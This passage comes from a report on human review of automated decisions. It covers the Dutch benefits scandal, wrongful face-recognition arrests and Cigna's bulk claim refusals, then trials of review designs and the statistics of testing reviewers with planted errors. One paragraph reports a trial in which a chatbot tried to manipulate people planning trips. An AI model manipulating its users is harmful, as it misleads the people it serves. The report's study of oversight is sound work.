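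### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax authority, used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff would examine. The official study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) stresses that staff always made the decision on the applications the model selected. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically.

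Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff could see the application but not why the model had scored it highly. One of the model's factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a reviewer who didn't know that could hardly allow for it.

The reviewers had full formal authority to raise a benefit, leave it unchanged, cut it or stop it. But the office applied the law so strictly that a family could have to repay everything it had received because of a missing signature. Amnesty International adds that the tax authority had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of pursuing them.

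The Dutch model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The model would score fairly well by DWP's measure of a correct referral, even though the staff's own decisions were part of the problem.

The official study examined a sample of files chosen to cover every kind of outcome. Staff had asked for more information in 448 of the 600 childcare cases that came from the model. In 221 of these they received no reply or an incomplete one, and they sent a reminder in only 71 of those. In some procedures the office stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder, although the law required it to wait for an answer.

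The study found no sign that staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways, and staff telephoned those selected by the model more often. This is some evidence against automation bias. However, the comparison group for childcare was made up of people the office already regarded as high-risk because they received large sums, so if the words "high risk" made staff stricter, they would have been stricter with both groups. The study also did not assess whether any individual decision was right.

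The process would have been unfair even if every reviewer had treated every file alike. The model sent people without Dutch nationality into a harsh procedure more often than others, so they would still have suffered more from it.

The model was only part of the scandal. It selected more than 80,000 people, of whom the state had recognised about 5,500 as victims by January 2024. The total number of recognised victims now exceeds 43,000. Officials also chose targets themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

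Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. An assessment might well have caught the citizenship factor, which the Dutch privacy regulator ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. The regulator then fined the tax office €2.75 million, a penalty mentioned in Dutch News' later article *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). But an assessment of the software alone would not have covered the clawback rules or the missing reminders.

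### Compensation in the Netherlands

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and recognised victims have received more than €40,000 on average, according to a government statement (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, 2026). Claims for further losses, such as losing a home or a job, are still moving slowly. In September 2026 the responsible minister warned that the government could miss its target of making an offer to every remaining claimant by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*).

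Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the recognised victims of the benefits scandal were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had accepted parents' word that they never received a letter before their benefit stopped, and had kept its staff from checking the records of letters sent. The ministry did not explicitly deny the story but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the state twice had staff decide cases without the relevant evidence, the second time in the parents' favour.

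On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of one victim for their own losses. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, in De Dagelijkse Standaard, explains that the court called the family's case exceptional, so other children won't automatically succeed. A week later, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

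### Arrests after false face matches

ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* reports that 15 people in the United States are known to have been wrongly arrested after a false face match. One of them, Robert Dillon, spent a night in jail after software gave his photograph a similarity score of 93 per cent, which does not mean there was a 93 per cent chance that he was the man the police wanted.

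*AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit* reports that under the police department's rules, a facial recognition match was an investigative lead, not an identification. The officer was free to drop Dillon as a suspect and had a written reason to look for more evidence.

ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer had Dillon's photograph shown in a line-up to a witness who had not seen the crime, then left evidence of Dillon's innocence out of his application for an arrest warrant. The allegations describe a problem that other cases share, which is that several people can review a match without providing independent checks.

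Face recognition software searches a database for the face most like the suspect's. If the culprit isn't in the database, it can still return an innocent lookalike. Police then put that person's photograph beside photographs of people who look less like the suspect, and the witness picks the lookalike for the same reason the software did, so the line-up seems to confirm the match but adds little independent evidence. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports at least seven wrongful arrests after line-ups of this kind. A judge who signs the warrant sees a match and a witness identification, and knows only what the officer writes down about the rest of the case.

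The volunteers in the face-matching experiment had no witness's apparent confirmation to mislead them.

In Reno, Nevada, Killinger is suing over a similar arrest. According to his complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened because it needed corroboration and had none. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in 2024 for a wrongful arrest and agreed to stop its police from making arrests based only on a facial recognition match followed directly by a line-up.

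These lawsuits don't show how often officers correctly reject a false match, because nobody has a reason to sue when an officer compares two photographs, decides they show different people and drops the match.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has used a system called PxDx to check claims for certain tests and treatments, most of them costing a few hundred dollars. The system compares the test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis. If the pairing is on Cigna's list, the company pays automatically; otherwise, a company doctor signs the refusal.

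In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported, based on internal records and interviews with former officials, that doctors could refuse these claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a single month.

At 1.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At one minute per claim, they would have taken 5,000 hours. Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) reports that former employees also said doctors signed refusals in batches, so the doctors may not have looked at each claim individually. A doctor who took a minute to sign a batch of 50 refusals would also average 1.2 seconds per claim.

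Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" in its reply to ProPublica. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost procedures. It may well do that for patients whose claims match, but the complaint concerns patients whose claims don't. A doctor who has only a list of mismatched codes has no medical reason to disagree with it.

The number of incorrect refusals is unknown. According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee pointed out that people who appealed against Cigna's refusals won about 80 per cent of the time. But her figure came from outside the company's commercial plans, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Many others may have paid a bill of a few hundred dollars instead of appealing.

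The only known advance check was a legal review. A former official who helped design the programme recalled that it seemed to fall into a "legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Their approval indicated that they thought the company could defend the process, but it did not measure how often the process would refuse care that patients were entitled to.

Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023, claiming that it had denied them the thorough and fair review that state law requires. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to proceed.

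### What Arizona now requires

Arizona's HB 2175, signed in May 2025, has applied since 1 July 2026. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a request for advance approval on medical grounds, its medical director must individually review the refusal, using independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the signed bill.

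The provisions in the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the signed law do not mention AI, although another House summary shows that an earlier version banned using AI to refuse claims. Leaving AI out makes the provisions broader in one way, because they also cover a plain list of codes like Cigna's. Supporters still describe the law as being about AI, and Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) calls it one of the first to stop insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker.

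Signing refusals in batches would be hard to reconcile with individual review. But the summary includes no minimum review time and no requirement that insurers measure how many of their refusals are wrong. A director who opened each file for ten seconds could claim to have complied, and a patient would struggle to prove otherwise. According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, since September 2025 the director no longer has to sign the letter refusing advance approval, although the insurer must keep an internal record of who was responsible.

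### What the cases can support

| Case | Output | What the reviewer saw, and time | Power to change the result | Assessment beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, online version | A debt based on averaged income | No reviewer | Only on appeal, one debt at a time | Lawyers advised against averaging; the government went ahead |
| MiDAS, computer alone | A fraud finding and penalty | No reviewer | Only on appeal, within 30 days | None known |
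| MiDAS with an investigator | A suspected fraud | The case; time unknown | Yes, but agency practice allowed averaging | None known |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A list of high-risk applications | The application, not the reasons for its score; time unknown | Yes, under very strict rules | None of the risks to human rights |
| Face matches | A similar face and a score | Photographs and other evidence; time unknown | Yes; in Dillon's case, policy called a match only a lead | None known |
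| Cigna | A mismatch between diagnosis and treatment | Reportedly batches of claims without files; 1.2 seconds on average | Formally yes | Approval by company lawyers |

In all but two of the cases, a person with the power to reject the decision approved it, and the harm happened anyway. This counts against the view that human review can replace a risk assessment. Reviewers also had no control over much of what went wrong, such as the averaging of wages, the citizenship factor or a screen that listed claims in batches. The two cases without a reviewer give the view some support, because a caseworker with payslips and the authority to use them would have spared many Australians a false debt.

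These cases can't show how common such failures are, because the inquiries followed scandals. Suppose 1,000 agencies have people review software's outputs and ten of them cause a scandal. Investigators would find poor review in all ten, whether the reviewers at the other 990 were excellent or merely lucky. There is also no scandal to investigate when a city tests a model and drops it, as Amsterdam did with one for welfare applications.

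Some failures also stay hidden. A patient who pays the bill instead of appealing does not appear in appeal statistics, and a suspect may never learn that a face match led the police to him. The known cases could therefore make human review look either better or worse than it is, and more scandals of the same kind would not show which.

Michigan comes closest to an exception, because its agency reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from those 22 months, not just those reported in newspapers. The review did not uphold 44 per cent of the findings that an investigator had handled.

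## Ways to improve review and how they did in trials

Michigan's investigators might have avoided many false accusations by phoning the claimant first. An agency can require its staff to do this, or it can change the reviewer's task so that the evidence is hard to skip. Researchers have tried several changes to the task. Some made people less likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong, so they did little for overall accuracy. A tool that took reviewers straight to the relevant page did better.

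### Judging before seeing the output

People who see a recommendation before they study a case tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to hide the system's output until reviewers have recorded their own view.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible problems. Eleven saw the software's answers alongside each X-ray. The other eight entered their own diagnosis first, then saw the software's answers and could change their minds.

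When the software flagged a problem, radiologists who had made their own judgement first agreed with it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for those who had not. Agreeing less often helped only when the software was wrong. The table covers problems on which experts seldom disagree, because the correct answers are most reliable for these.

| Correct diagnoses | Saw the output at once | Judged first |
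|---|---|---|
| When the software was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, judging first raises accuracy by four points when the software is wrong and lowers it by two when the software is right. It would raise overall accuracy only if the software were wrong more than a third of the time, and this software was wrong on 6 per cent of all the diagnoses. The trial was too small to establish differences of this size, so the one-third threshold is only a rough guide.

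The software's flags influenced the radiologists most when problems were not urgent. For critical problems, the two groups agreed with the flags almost equally often (67 and 65 per cent), perhaps because the radiologists took more care when an animal's life was at risk.

Radiologists who made their diagnosis before seeing the software's output took no extra time, but they hardly used the software afterwards. They changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5 per cent of those on which they and the software disagreed. An agency that hides its software's output until staff have decided may get little more than their unaided judgement.

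Reviewers can also feel reassured when the software agrees with them, even if both are wrong. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. If Lund's caseworker had judged first from a file without her payslip, he might have suspected undeclared income himself and then taken the software's recommendation as confirmation.

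### Making the reviewer stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One group of participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, a second had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants included in the analysis looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates. The researchers built a simulated AI that suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants worked without the AI, and others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation.

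| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, a forcing step more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly, but people with a forcing step still did much worse than those who had never seen the AI. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy across the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 67 per cent of people with a forcing step answered correctly, compared with about 72 per cent of those without one. The three forcing steps gave similar results.

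Participants tended to like and trust a system more when they handled its wrong suggestions badly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among 214 people reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, but participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful. Asking both kinds may have been no better than asking one, and possibly worse. An agency that lets its staff choose the questions they like best could therefore end up with less effective ones.

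Results were less encouraging in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a trial in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. Without a warning, they followed the recommendations it steered them towards 72 per cent of the time. A warning they could dismiss reduced this to 54 per cent. When they had to write a reply to the warning before continuing, the figure was 63 per cent, not reliably different from either of the other two.

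The required reply could be a single letter, because the researchers set no minimum length and did not check the content. Requiring a manager to type "reviewed independently" in a box has the same weakness. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, warns that forcing may even worsen automation bias, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

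Agencies often hope explanations will help staff notice when the software is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with about 100 people in each group. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that led to the answer.

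On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the AI and 82 per cent for people working alone. In the bail and loan experiments, people who saw a model's prediction had done worse than the model. Here, people and the AI were about equally accurate and made different mistakes, so each could make up for some of the other's.

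Explanations did not reliably improve on this. They helped people when the AI was right, but on two of the three tasks they made people less accurate when it was wrong, probably because a good argument for a wrong answer is still persuasive. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve the results either, so poor wording was probably not the main problem.

Later work identifies when explanations help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people relied less on wrong outputs when the task was hard to do alone and the explanation was easy to follow. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only if it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't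 allow easy verification.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People relied on wrong AI suggestions least when they got full explanations, more when they got partial ones, and most when they got none. Anyone can check a route by adding up the distances, but a judge has no such way to check a forecast that a defendant will miss court, however clearly the software explains it.

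The explanation "undeclared income in April" makes the refusal sound reasonable to Lund's caseworker. Adding "see payslip, page four" would let him check the claim in half a minute.

### An assistant that points to the evidence

The clearest success comes from a trial of software for reviewing court papers. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment and win without a trial. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases, so the court's check is often the only one. The court's lawyers have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements.

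*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for companies that buy old debts. In 4 per cent, a serious defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10 per cent the court should have awarded less, and in 32 per cent the company should have corrected its papers first.

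The researchers built an assistant based on a language model. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages and copies out quotations and tables. It then checks that each of these appears in the original documents and discards any that don't. After this check, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages. A case file averages about 55 pages, so the assistant spares the reviewer a lot of searching.

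Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour session that included 80 minutes of training. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student checked seven requirements in each of 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Law students working separately from the trial had already labelled the cases, three to a case, and the majority answer counted as correct.

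Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it, at about 94 per cent compared with 88 per cent, and spent 26 per cent less time on each requirement. They were also about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, though that difference could be chance. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching many pages, such as the balance of the debt when the original lender wrote it off, where errors fell by 62 per cent.

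The two kinds of error have different victims. If a reviewer misses a defect, the defendant may have to pay money he does not owe. If she rejects papers that are in order, a company with a valid claim has to wait. The published rates for each requirement imply these totals over 204 case reviews in each group:

| Errors | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
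| Sound items wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | about 145 | about 77 |

Most of the improvement was therefore a drop in wrongful rejections, which benefits the companies. Defendants benefited too, because students with the assistant caught eight more defects, but six of those concerned a single requirement, that the company must not request more in the judgment than it did in its original complaint. Students with the assistant missed seven defects concerning the debtor's address, and those without it missed six. Each group missed three of the six defects in the debt's chain of ownership.

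Some of the remaining errors came from over-reliance on the assistant. Students rejected most of its wrong recommendations, but they accepted a few and so made errors that unassisted students had avoided. The time limit may also have affected the results. If a student ran out of time, the website recorded the unanswered requirements as satisfied, so any defects in them counted as missed. Unassisted students were slower, so this could have added more missed defects to their results.

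The assisted students had both citations and recommendations, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment which suggests that pointing to the evidence matters. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with reading legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut their time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

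The researchers who built the assistant ran the trial themselves, in a single session with students new to the work. Court staff have more experience, but they would use the assistant for months and might stop opening the links over that time. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court to find out whether this happens.

### A second reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric matches. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on who wins when the two disagree. Take the invented reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of wrong denials and wrongly changes 3 per cent of right ones, and add a colleague with the same rates who works independently. For 10,000 recommended denials, 500 of them wrong, the results would be:

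| Rule | Wrongful denials left | Wrongful grants added | Total errors | Harm at five to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 300 | 285 | 585 | 1,785 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 180 | 561 | 741 | 1,461 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 420 | 9 | 429 | 2,109 |

An agency that wants to protect applicants should let either reviewer overturn a denial. Of the options in the table, requiring a supervisor to approve every change produces the fewest errors but harms applicants the most.

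These figures assume that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes won't be independent if both look at the same incomplete screen, or if the second reads the first one's note before opening the file. In the flight simulator, adding a second person at the screen did not reduce errors.

Disagreements emerge when reviewers assess cases separately. When Worledge and colleagues had research assistants label the court cases independently, pairs of assistants disagreed about the date of the last payment in 12 per cent of cases. Each assistant took about 14 minutes per case, more than three times as long as the court's lawyers have for each one. A busy agency would probably have to reserve independent second readings for its most serious decisions.

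### Sending only uncertain cases to people

An agency can also have software decide the easy cases and send the rest to human reviewers, who then have more time for each file. This works if the software's confidence is a good predictor of its mistakes.

In the experiment on beer and book reviews, Bansal and colleagues divided each set of 50 reviews in half by the AI's confidence. The less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight wrong answers, an error rate of 28 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the other half. The hypothetical reviewer reduces errors only when the software is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time, so if all errors count equally, he would help with the less confident half and do more harm than good with the other.

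The researchers had chosen clear examples, and had to correct the AI's confidence scores first because the originals were unreliable. When the AI was unsure, a design that also showed people the case against its answer made them agree with it less, but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

The main objection to this arrangement is that no person would review cases like the eighth error, where the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Lund's case could easily be one of these, since the software can't read her payslip. A refusal that no person reviews would also be a solely automated decision under European law. An agency could avoid both problems by letting the software approve cases when its confidence is high and sending every proposed refusal to a person.

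### Seeded errors

Airports keep baggage screeners alert by testing them during ordinary work. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, and afterwards displays a notice that it was a test. The airport learns how many of these test images its staff catch, and the screeners get practice at spotting weapons they might otherwise never see.

Lund's agency could copy this by taking closed cases whose facts it has verified, attaching a wrong recommendation to each, and putting them in the caseworkers' queue. It would switch off the letters for these cases so that a missed error harms nobody. If the software is wrong once in 100 files, a caseworker who reads 60 files a day sees a real error about every day and a half. One seeded error a day would nearly triple the number he sees. He could also learn within minutes whether he caught each seeded error, whereas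 he may never hear about a real mistake.

An agency can test caseworkers by planting mistakes in benefits files, but realistic test files are harder to make than the fake gun images used to test airport baggage screeners. If the agency plants only crude mistakes, such as a wrong date of birth, caseworkers will catch them and the agency will overestimate how well they catch subtle ones. The agency also has to include cases in which the recommendation is known to be right, because staff who expect planted mistakes may start to reject good outputs.

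The scoring fault in Allegheny County showed that such a test can reveal how people treat wrong outputs at work. It is less certain that regularly seeding wrong outputs would make caseworkers more careful, because the argument for it relies on an analogy with airport screeners, who search one image at a time and have no applicant's story to weigh.

### Time, authority, training and protection

Reviewers need time to use a screen design for it to help them. In Los Angeles, six of 92 randomly chosen requests had serious defects, but the court rejected none of the 92 on the grounds covered by the audit. Law students working without the assistant rejected eight of 11 cases with such defects. They had ten minutes instead of four, which may explain some of the difference, but they also had a checklist and knew that researchers were watching.

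Reviewers also respond to what their employer rewards. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people followed wrong outputs less often when they could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly. A benefits agency that measures only the number of files closed gives its staff the opposite incentive. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who supervise AI agents and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing an automatic test as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers were experienced and mostly worked at one large technology company. Caseworkers who know less about the software may well take cruder shortcuts.

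The evidence on training is mixed, and much of it comes from medicine and doesn't involve AI. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who had learned about common errors of judgement made fewer mistakes in written test cases. Medical students who had learned to stop and question their first impression made as many mistakes as before. Neither result shows how long the effects of such training last in a busy office.

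Giving reviewers the authority to disagree, and protecting those who do, has less experimental support. The case for both comes from examples such as Poland, where counsellors who feared their supervisors almost never changed a profile. An agency could test protection fairly easily by promising randomly chosen teams that managers would not hold overrides against them. It would need to measure correct and incorrect overrides separately, because the promise might increase both.

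### What regulators ask for

The legal requirements for reviewers have very uneven evidence behind them.

| Requirement | Found in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can interpret the output | AI Act | Trials: explanations help when people can check them, and can mislead when they can't |
| Reviewers know about automation bias and have training | AI Act | Mixed trials, many without AI |
| Reviewers consider the relevant evidence | 2018 GDPR guidelines | The default-judgment trial supports tools that point to it |
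| Reviewers form their own view | Colorado's rules | Trials: less agreement with wrong outputs, but also with right ones |
| Reviewers have enough time | Colorado's rules | Indirect comparisons |
| Reviewers have authority and support | AI Act | Reasoning and case histories |
| Two people confirm a match | AI Act, for some biometric systems | A student experiment on a different task found no benefit |

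Reviewers need at least the authority to change an output, and no trial is needed to show this, because without that authority they can't correct errors however well trained they are. Trials are useful for the harder question of how much freedom to give reviewers, because letting every reviewer overturn any output may add more errors than it removes.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 test, whether the person accepted the output mainly because a machine produced it, is harder to apply. An agency can't tell from a case file, because a caseworker's signature looks the same whether they agreed after careful thought or out of habit. But it can compare people who see the output with people who don't. In the experiment with meals, when the AI was wrong, about half of the people without it found the right ingredient, compared with only 8 per cent of those who saw its suggestion and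 explanation. Most of the people who answered wrongly with the AI's help were repeating its answer, and many of them would probably have found the right one without it.

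## How to assess a system together with its reviewers

Comparing caseworkers who see a recommendation with those who don't is one part of a larger test of the software and its reviewers as a single process. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditors, warns that reviewers may not check outputs effectively if nobody tests the process in a structured way. An agency like Lund's could run most of this test on closed cases, before the software affects anyone.

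### Testing the software, the caseworkers and the two together

The agency first writes down which decision the software affects and what a mistake does to the person concerned. For Lund, a wrongful denial means months without help with the rent. The agency also decides at this point how much worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful grant.

It then takes several hundred closed cases and has experienced staff establish the right answer to each, using payslips, appeal files and information from employers. It uses these cases to measure the error rates of the software alone, caseworkers alone, and caseworkers who see the software's recommendation. Caseworkers would remember a file they had already judged, so each file should go to two caseworkers chosen at random, only one of whom sees the recommendation. Everyone should work at their normal pace.

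In an earlier example, the software wrongly denied 4 per cent of applicants with regular pay and 8 per cent of those with irregular pay. Human review reduced these rates to 2 and 5.6 per cent. Suppose the agency also finds that its caseworkers wrongly deny 3 per cent of each group when they work without the software.

| Applicants wrongly denied | Regular pay | Irregular pay |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4% | 8% |
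| Caseworkers alone | 3% | 3% |
| Caseworkers who see the recommendation | 2% | 5.6% |

Review improves on the software alone for both groups, but people with irregular pay were better off before the agency bought the software. An agency that compared only the software's results with and without review would miss this. Only the middle row shows it, and agencies rarely measure it.

The agency will be tempted to leave out files on which the experienced staff disagree, but this can also make the results look too good. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Yorke had a language model sort 1,200 questions from members of Parliament to Britain's prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with human coders' labels. She repeated this with eight reasonable set-ups of the same model. Her standard set-up matched the coders on 69.6 per cent of questions.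 When she kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the figure rose to 79.0 per cent, although no answer had changed. An agency that drops disputed files should report how many it dropped and whose they were.

### People the software passes over

The test also needs some files that the software didn't flag, chosen at random. Staff shouldn't know which files it had flagged.

Suppose a tool like DWP's scans 10,000 messages for signs that someone may come to harm. It flags 1,000, of which 150 turn out to be urgent. Staff read 300 of the other 9,000 and find six urgent messages, or 2 per cent. This suggests that the tool missed about 180 urgent messages and found only 45 per cent of the total. Because this estimate is based on only six messages, the real number missed could plausibly be from about 80 to 390. Even so, the agency now knows that the tool misses many people, which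 it could not have learned from the flagged messages.

### Which cases reach a reviewer

Some agencies send a reviewer only the software's low-confidence outputs. Yorke tried a rule of this kind, under which a person would check any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, the rule selected between 0.9 and 41 per cent of the answers.

Her standard set-up would have sent 36 per cent of answers to a reviewer, including about 240 of the 365 that differed from the coders' labels (calculated from her figures). In another set-up, the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered. It was almost as accurate overall, but the same rule would have sent a reviewer only about six of its 378 wrong answers. A reviewer who corrects 70 per cent of the errors he sees would correct 46 per cent of all errors in the standard set-up and about 1 per cent in the other.

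The low figure may come partly from a flaw in how the experiment extracted the score. When the model reasons first, the score can come from a point in the text before the final answer, so it may not measure confidence in that answer. An agency could make the same mistake and still truthfully write that a human checks every uncertain case. Yorke studied one task and one older model, GPT-4o, and did not test any reviewers. Her percentages therefore do not show what a benefits agency would find, but they are a good reason for the agency to count how many known errors its own rule sends to a person.

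### What 60 planted errors can show

Seeded errors measure the correction rate directly. Suppose an agency plants 60 wrong recommendations and its caseworkers correct 42. The correction rate in the test is 70 per cent, but a different 60 errors would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives:

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60) = 0.70 ± 0.12

The interval runs from about 58 to 82 per cent, so the caseworkers may miss fewer than one wrong refusal in five, or more than two in five. If the agency repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

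If the caseworkers correct all 60 planted errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that they are certain never to miss an error. A better approach is to calculate how often an imperfect team would catch all 60. A team that misses 5 per cent of errors in the long run would do so with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so 5 per cent is roughly the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of planted errors. In an agency whose software recommends 500 wrongful denials a year, a 5 per cent miss rate would leave 25 people without money they were entitled to.

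Correction rates are harder to estimate for small groups. If 12 of the 60 errors concern people with irregular pay and caseworkers correct eight, the rate is 67 per cent, but a method suited to small samples gives an interval from about 39 to 86 per cent. Even if caseworkers correct all 12, they may still be missing up to 22 per cent of such errors. With so few errors, a finding of "no significant difference between groups" provides almost no evidence of fairness. An agency would need more than 90 planted errors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between correction rates of 50 and 30 per cent. It should therefore plant extra errors in the files of small groups whose members would be badly hurt by a mistake.

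These calculations also assume that the result for each planted error is independent, even though a few people review them all. If six caseworkers review ten planted errors each and their habits differ moderately (a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person), the interval around 70 per cent widens to about 54 to 86 per cent.

Estimating the false override rate can require a much larger test. When the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time and caseworkers correct 70 per cent of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if they wrongly change fewer than about 3.7 per cent of right outputs. If they change 30 out of 1,000, the confidence interval is roughly 2 to 4 per cent, which includes 3.7 per cent, so the agency still can't be sure that review helps. The amount of testing needed also depends on how the agency weighs different harms. If it counts a wrongful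 denial as five times as bad as a wrongful grant, the acceptable rate of wrong changes rises to about 18 per cent. Sixty right outputs could then be enough, because two wrong changes among them would put the top of the interval at about 11 per cent.

### Limits that stop the launch

The agency should decide before the test which results would make it abandon or delay the system. It might refuse to launch if any group would suffer more wrongful denials than under caseworkers alone, or if the correction rate is below 60 per cent.

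The assessment also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. A result of 42 out of 60 passes a 60 per cent limit if only the score counts, but fails if the whole confidence interval has to lie above the limit. Under the first rule, applicants bear the risk that the system and its reviewers passed by luck. The second rule makes the agency pay for a larger test or improve the review, which seems fairer, since the agency chose the software.

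Official guidance doesn't set these limits. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents and found that they call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices about measures and pass marks to providers and public bodies. In one British framework's example, a system passes if reviewers judge more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. A system could pass that test even if most of its unacceptable outputs concerned one small group.

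A pass applies only to the software and working conditions that the agency tested. The agency should repeat the test after an update, a rise in caseload or a change in who applies, and plant a few errors every month in between. Five a month is only 60 a year, so a gradual decline in how many the reviewers catch would take a long time to show. The software may also give the same applicant different recommendations on different days. When Yorke ran one set-up five times without changing it, 5.4 per cent of the questions received a different label at least once.

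Someone also needs the power to act on bad results. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist covers performance indicators, analysis of what caused a failure, and whether operators have the authority to suspend the system's outputs.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

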